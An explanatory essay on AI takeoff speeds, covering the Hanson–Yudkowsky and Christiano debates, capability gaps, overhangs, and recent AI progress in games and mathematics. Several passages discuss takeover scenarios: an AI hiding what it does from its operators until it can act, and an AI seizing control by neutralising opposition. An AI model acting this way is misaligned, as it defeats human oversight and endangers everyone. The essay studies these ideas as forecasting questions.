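# How fast early general AI could gain the abilities it lacks, and what slow and fast takeoff assume

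## What do slow and fast takeoff mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond those of any person. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it will happen and how long it would last. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why the length matters. In a fast takeoff, people have less time to respond to warning signs and to study the systems that come just before dangerous ones. A single developer or state also has a better chance of gaining a lead that nobody can close.

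### Basic terms

Takeoff starts with early general AI, the first AI systems that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people but are not yet better than experts at every one. It ends with superintelligence, AI that clearly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The capability gap is the set of abilities that superintelligence has and early general AI lacks.

Many writers call the starting point artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson reserves the term for AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can, including the thinking part of a plumber's job. A forecaster with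 a less demanding definition dates the start of takeoff earlier, and so measures a longer takeoff for the same events. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts, criticizes this in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which inflates their estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

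Developers first train an AI system and then run it. In training, computers adjust the system's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it does better on a large set of examples or practice tasks. Running the trained system on new work is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or "compute". A developer with enough chips can run many copies of one trained system at once, so a single training run can yield a large workforce.

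A developer can make a system more capable with more chips or with algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same amount of computing. Forecasters often multiply the two together. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines effective compute as compute times the quality of the algorithms. A developer that doubles its computing power and also finds methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

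### A short history of the question

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea to a paper that Good, a British mathematician, published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly, since each round of redesign could take an hour or a decade.

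In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the timetable in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their slang for a sudden, self-powered leap in ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a change more like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected that once an AI passed a certain point, it would start improving its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier.

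Hanson took this to mean that one AI could go in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He estimated that this would take over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, far outside what economists or AI researchers would forecast. In his experience, even dozens of factors that speed each other up usually produce steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would first need some years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would hold equally well if the foom lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long.

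By then the two were arguing as much about where takeoff would happen as about how fast it would be. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson has said he finds it plausible that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, and that economic growth may greatly accelerate as they do. But he doubts the "local explosion", in which one machine from one small project overtakes everybody else within weeks.

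The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by their duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Usage has shifted since Bostrom's book. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he meant a change that takes only years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano cared more about the order of events than their duration. He expected competing developers to build weaker systems first, and those systems to have already transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrived.

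Writers now usually use the terms as Christiano does. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker but still very powerful systems transform the world first. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, with little transformation beforehand. Even a slow takeoff would be quick compared with any earlier technology.

### Measuring ability

The classic measure is the time from early general AI to superintelligence, but both end points are hard to define. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that it is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming what it could achieve in the world, and she prefers to look at physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure would then be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year.

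On the fast view, AI automates AI research and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months or less. On the slow view, the loop of AI improving AI also needs automated factories and chip production, so it speeds up gradually and people see physical signs of it earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect it to speed up research somewhat, without either kind of takeoff.

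Davidson wanted a number for the collective ability of all AI systems, and chose the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020:

weight of a task = money people earn doing that task ÷ money people earn doing all tasks

AI counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year of making that a priority. Davidson's main measure also requires enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Takeoff then runs from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%. The length of this period is the main output of his model.

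The weights make the measure concrete, but they also tie it to an economy in which AI researchers earned a tiny part of all wages. If AI took over all of their research, the share would barely change, even though the pace of everything afterwards might depend on it. Davidson also concedes that nobody can measure the share directly today.

### Measuring world output

Christiano's test uses only world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which statisticians already estimate. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. At recent growth rates of about 3% a year, a doubling takes more than two decades.

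World output has nearly always passed this kind of test. AI Impacts looked for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. They found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, though the second is less certain because the records are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. In the historical series that Davidson uses, the doubling time fell from 539 years for the doubling that ended in 1500 to 223, then 83, then 33 years by 1913, and each fall was by less than a factor of three. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be a more abrupt change than industrialisation.

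Christiano's position is clearest in an example from the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output at 1 for simplicity.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
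| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5, as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the preceding four years, total output rises from 1.01 to 2, which is slightly less than double. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make up the difference, so this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff.

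Tripling is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If human output stays constant and AI output multiplies by g each year, total output first doubles within a year once AI output reaches 1/(g − 2) of human output. For g = 3, AI output must equal human output. For g = 4, it must reach half of human output, and total output grows by only about 50% in the four years before that, so takeoff is fast. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year.

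When he wrote the comment, Christiano thought the economic output of AI was growing more than threefold a year, but he still expected the real world to be slower than the example. One reason is that people and AI complement each other, producing more together than they would separately, and even a modest amount of this slows takeoff considerably. Chips, factories and large experiments also multiply more slowly than AI labour. On the other hand, a far larger share of AI labour than of human labour may go into AI research, so progress could speed up while AI is still doing the work of millions of people rather than billions. In the comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, from 30% in 2018, with almost all of it on cases near the boundary with slow takeoff.

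### When output moves too late

In the example, world output is growing at 7% a year two years before AI catches up with people. Individual countries have grown that fast for long periods, and many people would not take it as a sign that something extraordinary was about to happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has a more basic objection to output as a measure. He argues that the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out. Loss of influence and faster growth would both be effects of AI's abilities, but he thinks they are only loosely linked, because they may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. A new product may take years to spread through the economy, while an AI system trying to take control would only have to neutralise its opposition. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European conquest.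 By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. He does not rely heavily on this parallel, and he allows that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano remained unconvinced because he expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier inventions. Each generation of AI could then change the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. So they mainly disagree about whether businesses can put AI to use faster than developers improve it.

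Davidson agrees that output lags behind ability, and he distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows. Regulation or a shortage of equipment could hold back the use of very capable AI for decades. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay the same. AI researchers draw a similar distinction in surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The dates themselves are not very reliable, since a change of wording shifts such answers by ten years or more, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by wording alone.

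### Speed and continuity

People often use "slow" to mean "smooth", but a smooth process can be fast. It passes through every intermediate level but may spend very little time at each. For example, something that doubles every month grows smoothly and is about 4,000 times larger after a year. Slow progress can also follow a sudden breakthrough, which could deliver early general AI and still leave decades of work to do.

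Much of a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about whether AI's effects will grow gradually as its abilities improve. Christiano had argued that before incredibly powerful AI there will be slightly worse AI with effects almost as large. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that its effects will be almost as large. He notes that there was an almost critical nuclear pile one hour before the first critical one. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. An AI's incentives can also change suddenly, since an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

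His examples show that smooth progress in technology can have abrupt effects, but not that it usually does. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception and thinks the historical record mostly supports his own view.

### Gap and speed

On any of these measures, the length of a takeoff depends on two quantities:

takeoff time = capability gap ÷ speed of crossing it

Suppose, for illustration, that turning early general AI into superintelligence takes 10,000 times more effective compute, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Takeoff would then last four years, because 10,000 is four factors of ten. If it took only 100 times more effective compute, takeoff would last two years.

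The speed may also change along the way, so the total time is the sum of the times for each step. If AI helps with the research and the speed doubles after every factor of ten, the four steps take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, or just under two years in all. If each step takes twice as long as the last because the easy discoveries have already been made, the total is fifteen years. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's book, reproduces his formula for the speed, which divides effort by difficulty. The speed could therefore rise or fall, depending on which of the two grows faster. A forecast of fast takeoff can assume either a narrow gap with no acceleration or a wide gap that AI crosses faster and faster, and evidence against one of these does not refute the other.

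## Could an early general AI quickly learn what it lacks?

An early general AI may lack an ability because its design rules it out, or only because it has not learned it yet. The researcher Lukas Gloor therefore distinguishes snapshot intelligence, which is what a mind can do now, from learning potential, which is what it could do after learning. If the capability gap consists mostly of things the system has yet to learn, it could close the gap without anyone inventing a better design.

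### Present ability and learning potential

Gloor imagines bringing newborn babies from the Stone Age to the present, where foster families raise them and give them a good education. Some would probably become fairly ordinary adults who cope with most of modern life. Stone Age adults, with much the same brains, could not read a bus timetable. Gloor uses the example to show that minds with nearly equal learning potential can differ enormously in ability. An early general AI's test results on the day of its release could therefore be a poor guide to what it will be able to do a year later.

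The babies would still need about twenty years and many teachers. Learning can close a wide gap, but the example gives no reason to think it does so quickly.

In his other thought experiment, about skill at learning, Gloor imagines uploading his 12-year-old self to a computer, making many copies, and giving them 1,000 years of subjective time to study the whole internet and come up with useful new ideas. He expects them to fail. He thinks copies of his 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but with some chance of being extremely useful. The older copies might be just mature enough to tell good information from bad, divide up the work sensibly and change a plan that is not working. Gloor thinks skill at learning may work like a switch. If so, a slight improvement could turn an AI that gets little out of the internet into one that keeps getting better at learning from it.

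He offers this tentatively, based on his intuition about one person at two ages, and allows that the change between 12 and 19 may be gradual. He also acknowledges that people who read advice on how to think and learn better rarely transform their lives, which counts against his idea. Perhaps most of them had already picked up the useful parts from other people, and an AI that had never had that chance would gain much more. But today's language models have already read the advice, so this explanation applies less well to them.

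Even without a switch, small differences can grow. Gloor compares two fifth-graders who score 95% and 100% on the same tests. If the better pupil is also more curious and chooses better books, each year of learning makes the next more productive, and by the end of university the two are far apart. How fast an AI would pull ahead this way depends on how long it takes to do the equivalent of a year's learning.

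### Three ways to gain an ability

The quickest way for an AI to gain an ability is to learn during use. It picks up what it needs from documents, instructions and the results of its own attempts, without any change to its weights. It loses what it has learned when the session ends, unless it keeps notes. Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on brain-like AI, gives an extreme example in *Foom & Doom 1*. He imagines asking a million very fast AI geniuses about cryptocurrency, which they have never come across. They spend a day reading and trying out code, which for them amounts to months or years, and end up knowing more than any human expert. Byrnes is describing superintelligence, so an early general AI would presumably learn less in a day.

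Further training, which changes the system's internal numbers, takes longer but can still be fast. AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of the program went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives these figures in a comment on Byrnes's essay, but warns that they make progress look too fast. The final version used a larger network and trained for much longer, and it seems to have needed more computation to cover the same range. Go also suits this kind of training unusually well, since a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won.

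Redesign is the slowest way to add an ability. Researchers change the system's structure or the way it learns, and then usually train a new one from scratch. Byrnes counts five years from a world without large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Part of that time went into building data centres and training specialists, and a later redesign could use both.

A takeoff could therefore last days, months or years depending on which abilities are missing, even if the system is equally far from superintelligence in each case. A system that only needs to read more could gain what it lacks much faster than one that must be redesigned before it can form long-term plans. The estimates for redesign assume that people do the research, so redesign could take less time if AI takes over that work.

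However an AI learns a new skill, its developer only has to train one system for all its copies to have that skill, whereas a hospital must train every surgeon separately. Copies can also share notes they make during use. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that starting millions of copies costs far less than training millions of employees. Once one copy can do a job, the supply of workers for that job depends mainly on the supply of chips.

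Passing skills between different systems is harder. In their debate, Yudkowsky predicted that even two AIs with the same design would form their thoughts in effectively different languages, while Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to get easier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, gives this point to Hanson because nearly all developers now use neural networks, and averaging the internal numbers of two variants of an image generator can produce a sensible blend of both. A commenter disagreed, arguing that language models can learn from one another's written output but have no good way to exchange knowledge directly. Both observations are consistent with a skill reaching every copy of one model almost at once, but reaching rival models only after more training.

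### Overhangs

An overhang is an existing resource that a new system could exploit at once. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have argued that a hardware overhang could cause a fast takeoff. If researchers discovered how to build a system that needs 1,000 chips to run, and their company already owned a million, they could run 1,000 copies immediately. If the company owned only 1,000 chips, they could run one copy and would have to wait a long time for factories to make more chips.

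Large companies already keep their chips busy training and running AI. A slightly better model of the same kind would have little spare capacity to use, although it could take over the chips its predecessor used. A large overhang requires a new method that achieves far more than existing ones with the same hardware.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* whether new ideas replace computing power or multiply its effect. If they replace it, steady growth in computing power smooths out progress even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they multiply it, an idea has a bigger effect the later it comes, because more computing power is available by then. Ngo leans towards multiplication for modern AI, though he says he is very uncertain. Researchers used to build specialist knowledge into their programs, but they increasingly look for general methods that make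 good use of huge amounts of computing power.

Written knowledge could also be an overhang, because people have recorded the results of centuries of work, and an AI that reads quickly could absorb them without repeating that work. Gloor extends the idea to culture in general, including tools. An advanced AI in the Stone Age would have had almost nothing to work with, while one today could use the internet, global markets and billions of connected machines.

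Developers have already used up part of this overhang. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, they generally train models such as GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written. An early general AI will probably know most of this material from the start, so it cannot leap ahead by reading it for the first time. It might still gain a lot by connecting findings in one field to problems they may solve in another, and by checking sources against each other, which could let it discard many errors. Nobody knows how much of this hidden knowledge there is.

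### The argument from chimpanzees to humans

The best-known evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still have similar brains, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 debate, Yudkowsky points out that evolution adds genes slowly and only a few at a time. It selected human brains for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also design nuclear plants. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He concludes that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

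Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing things or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made its ancestors much better at both could go unused for millions of years, until new circumstances made them advantageous. Evolution also does not favor traits because distant descendants will need them, and it acts on individuals, who gain much less from sharing knowledge than the group does. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early, while each still makes only a moderate difference.

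Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability, and that language models have become broadly capable in a shallower way than animals did. But he objects to treating smooth progress as the default. He thinks the human case shows that some ways of building minds generalise very widely, and that developers could come across one before weaker AI has had time to change the economy.

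Christiano's reply depends on two claims. Ngo gives a probability of roughly 50% to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives roughly 30% to the second, that people will keep finding all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems.

His doubts about chimpanzees come partly from research on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of learners up to and including the first one who gets it wrong is

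average length of chain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts for 10 learners, at 95% for 20 and at 99% for 100. Each gain in accuracy lengthens the chain by more than the last, so culture would rapidly become more valuable to a species that slowly became better at copying. Chimpanzees may have lacked advanced culture because it would have done them little good. If so, the human leap came from the nature of culture, and it would have happened even if a breeder had deliberately selected for culture. Ngo gives a 40% chance that this is the main explanation. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not select for culture, and 15% to culture being too complex for chimpanzees to acquire.

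As for developers, Ngo notes that the whole field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also know little about what happens inside the systems they train. They may end up training for whatever is easy to measure and hoping other abilities follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3. Evolution similarly produced human intelligence as a by-product of selecting for something else.

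A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that even developers who search clumsily would make steady progress in usefulness, provided they judged every system by how useful it was. This argument holds if usefulness comes in many small pieces. If one piece is very large, a developer who is looking for exactly the right thing can still gain it in one step.

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's reply seems unlikely to succeed on Ngo's numbers. If the reply needs both claims to be true and they are independent, its probability of success is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo still moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. He explained that he was by then answering a rebuttal to the support for one argument among many, and that each step had left out other relevant considerations.

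It may be more important to know what made humans so successful. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson attributes most of this success to culture. Language made human culture precise and portable, while free hands and wide travel made it more useful. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so humans could pull ahead without a great advance in the brain. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that several modest improvements to the brain were enough for language and culture. *New report*, Yudkowsky's outline of a long 2013 paper, lists as a research question how much of human success came from being individually smarter than chimpanzees and how much came from a one-time change.

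If culture caused most of the human leap in ability, that leap is weaker evidence about AI. Ngo told Yudkowsky that a sharp cultural shift helped cause it, and that AI training will include no such shift. Language models absorb human culture during their first training run, long before they reach human-level ability. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly traces the human leap to causes specific to evolution. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, whereas AI developers keep the results of training and build on them. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that AI will have other advantages that humans lacked. The ability to copy a skill to a million machines is surely one, but it would have to be assessed directly rather than inferred from a comparison of humans with chimpanzees.

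### Is competence mostly specific content?

Hanson doubts sudden leaps for a more general reason. He thinks a competent mind consists largely of specific knowledge and techniques, and that no single improvement makes all of them better. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he points out that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. Older AI researchers told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods at larger scale. He expects superintelligence to come mainly through vast amounts of content and computing, so a small team with one brilliant idea would still have to learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows.

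In 2008, Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff typed facts about the world into a database. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. It now holds about 25 million statements, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right to expect little of it.

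Language models support Hanson's belief in the importance of content much better than Cyc did. They depend on enormous amounts of human writing, and Google's report on PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the design of the model. But they also undermine the idea that content must be slow to gather. A training run takes in the written results of thousands of years of work within months, without anyone typing in facts one by one, and the developer can then copy the trained model as often as it likes.

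Some systems need no human content. AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go strategy and played better than programs that had learned from it. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human skill is a weak barrier to AI. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. Like the real world, StarCraft II has hidden information and far more complicated situations than Go.

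Hanson's case is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced factory manager knows which machine will fail in damp weather, and a good negotiator knows when the other side is bluffing. An AI would have to learn such things by watching or by trying, and if a machine fails only twice a year, the AI gets only two chances a year to learn from it. With copies in many factories, an AI could collect experience faster than any person, but people would first have to give it access.

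The pace also depends on how much it costs to teach AI each new field. Suppose a general system costs $100 billion to build and can then learn any of 1,000 occupations for $100 million each. Hardly any work is automated until the system exists, and learning all the occupations then costs another $100 billion. If each occupation instead costs $10 billion, learning them all costs $10 trillion, and AI takes over one field after another. Current models are between these two cases. A single model can translate, write programs and do mathematics, but developers still put much separate effort into training particular skills.

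### A new kind of AI

Byrnes argues that all this specific effort comes from using the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers will eventually find a much more powerful approach, similar to the human brain. He thinks that once this approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. If the work divides perfectly, 300 people can do 30 person-years of research in about five weeks. He says the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

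Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits into a fairly small genome, and eight billion people with essentially the same design can learn to farm, run companies or build rockets. When people want to control a new type of robot, they practise for a few hours, without needing a research project or a change to the brain's design. Byrnes expects that an AI with this general ability to figure things out would learn new fields in the same way.

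Byrnes also expects it to need very little computing. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. With somewhat better hardware, training might take a couple of weeks. The world would already have far more hardware than such a system needs, which is called a hardware overhang. Researchers would also have about 100,000 neuroscience papers on details of the brain, which they could quickly put to use once they understood the outline. He puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less. This estimate does not depend on AI speeding up its own development, which would shorten only the last part of that period.

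Byrnes thinks a weak version of a brain-like AI would stay obscure, unlike what one would normally expect of a new technology, because it could not take the shortcut of imitating human writing. Imitation helps language models a lot early on, but they then have more trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Any flaw that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from doing anything that language models cannot already do. Byrnes challenges those who expect slower progress to name an obstacle that would let such a system become impressive but then take hundreds of person-years to overcome.

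Greenblatt replies in the comments on the essay that he expects early versions to need perhaps 1,000 times more computing than a human brain to match top experts, and the improvements that close this gap to take a while. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a huge data centre will have trained a less efficient version that automates much of AI research. Developers would also combine the early versions with language models, so progress might continue along existing trends or exceed them. He adds that a simple core idea can take a long time to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but making them as good as they are took many years of research.

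Greenblatt also looks more closely at AlphaZero. Its record suggests that a developer would need 30 to 300 times more computing to take a Go program from two standard deviations above the median player, which is better than about 98% of players, to a strongly superhuman 7.5 standard deviations. For AI that matches top humans in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computing to add only about 1.2 standard deviations, so the same improvement would take roughly 40,000 times more computing. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the improvement would take about two years at AlphaZero's rate and about four and a half at the slower rate. A developer who already owned enough spare chips could go faster.

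Another commenter argued that evolution can only build a brain through steps that are each useful on their own. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 inventions, researchers who had found a few of them would have a weaker or more expensive AI and plenty of work left. But researchers may not find the pieces in a useful order. As someone else pointed out, engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

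Byrnes's forecast also depends on how far language models get in the meantime. In 2025, he expected them to remain helpful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming libraries. If they can do more of the research themselves, they may help find the better kind of AI sooner. Byrnes's 30 person-years also start only when the new system does something that language models cannot, so the more language models can do, the less of the takeoff that period covers.

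## How fast have AI systems gained missing abilities so far?

Language models have recently gained some abilities in a few years that earlier AI took decades to reach, but they have improved much less in other kinds of work. Nearly all of this record comes from the period leading up to early general AI, before any takeoff. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in November 2026, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but he found important areas where it falls well behind people.

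### Games and image recognition

The research group AI Impacts has measured how long computers took to go from the level of a weak or untrained person to that of the best people, or beyond.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) | superhuman (2006) | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner (before 1987) | superhuman (2017) | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
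| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| Image recognition | untrained person (2012) | trained person (2015) | 3 years |

The chess record is the most detailed, because players and programs have ratings on a common scale called Elo. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program from 1957 had a rating of about 800, which is typical of a beginner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the best machine rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006, when it reached 2902. By 2020 it was 3558. The best machine rating therefore rose by about 43 points a year before it passed the best human rating and 47 points a year afterwards. The 1957 rating is uncertain, but the record shows no sign that progress stalled or suddenly sped up as programs passed human level. Chess programs do not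 write better chess programs, though, so their history is weak evidence about AI that can improve AI.

Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best professionals by 2017 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). AlphaGo Zero covered the top part of that range in about a day of self-play. So researchers spent most of the thirty years finding the right method and waiting for faster hardware, and very little of it training programs to play.

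AI seems to have crossed the human range much faster in image recognition, but the range measured was probably narrower. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and contestants get five guesses at what each one shows. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. A program first beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. In 2015 another reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, whereas the best chess players are the best of millions who have tried. A gifted person who trained for years might do far better than 5.1%.

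General-purpose models now learn some games much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. Those runs were at the game's base difficulty, so the result does not show that the models can outperform the best players.

### Mathematics

AI has progressed most dramatically in mathematics, going from unreliable arithmetic to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about three years. In 2023 leading models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In the middle of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved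 the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

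FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, covers the later part of this period. Its original problems can take specialists hours or days to solve, and a computer can check the answers. When Epoch released it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model, and by September 2026 the best score was 94%. On Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. With so few problems left unsolved, the benchmark can no longer show how fast models are improving.

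Open problems do not have this limit, and counting those resolved gives a better idea of the pace than a few famous successes. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and more than sixty times the average pace for those years. The previous record for a single year was four. The recent pace may not last, since the remaining problems may be harder for AI.

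Progress was also very fast within 2026. In August, *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has accelerated discovery, counted only three problems from five well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9%. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% had a complete, computer-checked proof. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

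One of the October results was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip. The model proved that none lie in the strip's outer quarter. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected to see without a proof of the full hypothesis. The full proof came about six weeks later, so the intermediate stage was very short by the standards of mathematics.

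Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through many cases, make up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

It is less clear whether AI can develop new theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis does prove a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular properties, but it presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and a count of solved problems does not measure that.

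### Longer tasks

The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to the models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Models usually do better on shorter tasks.

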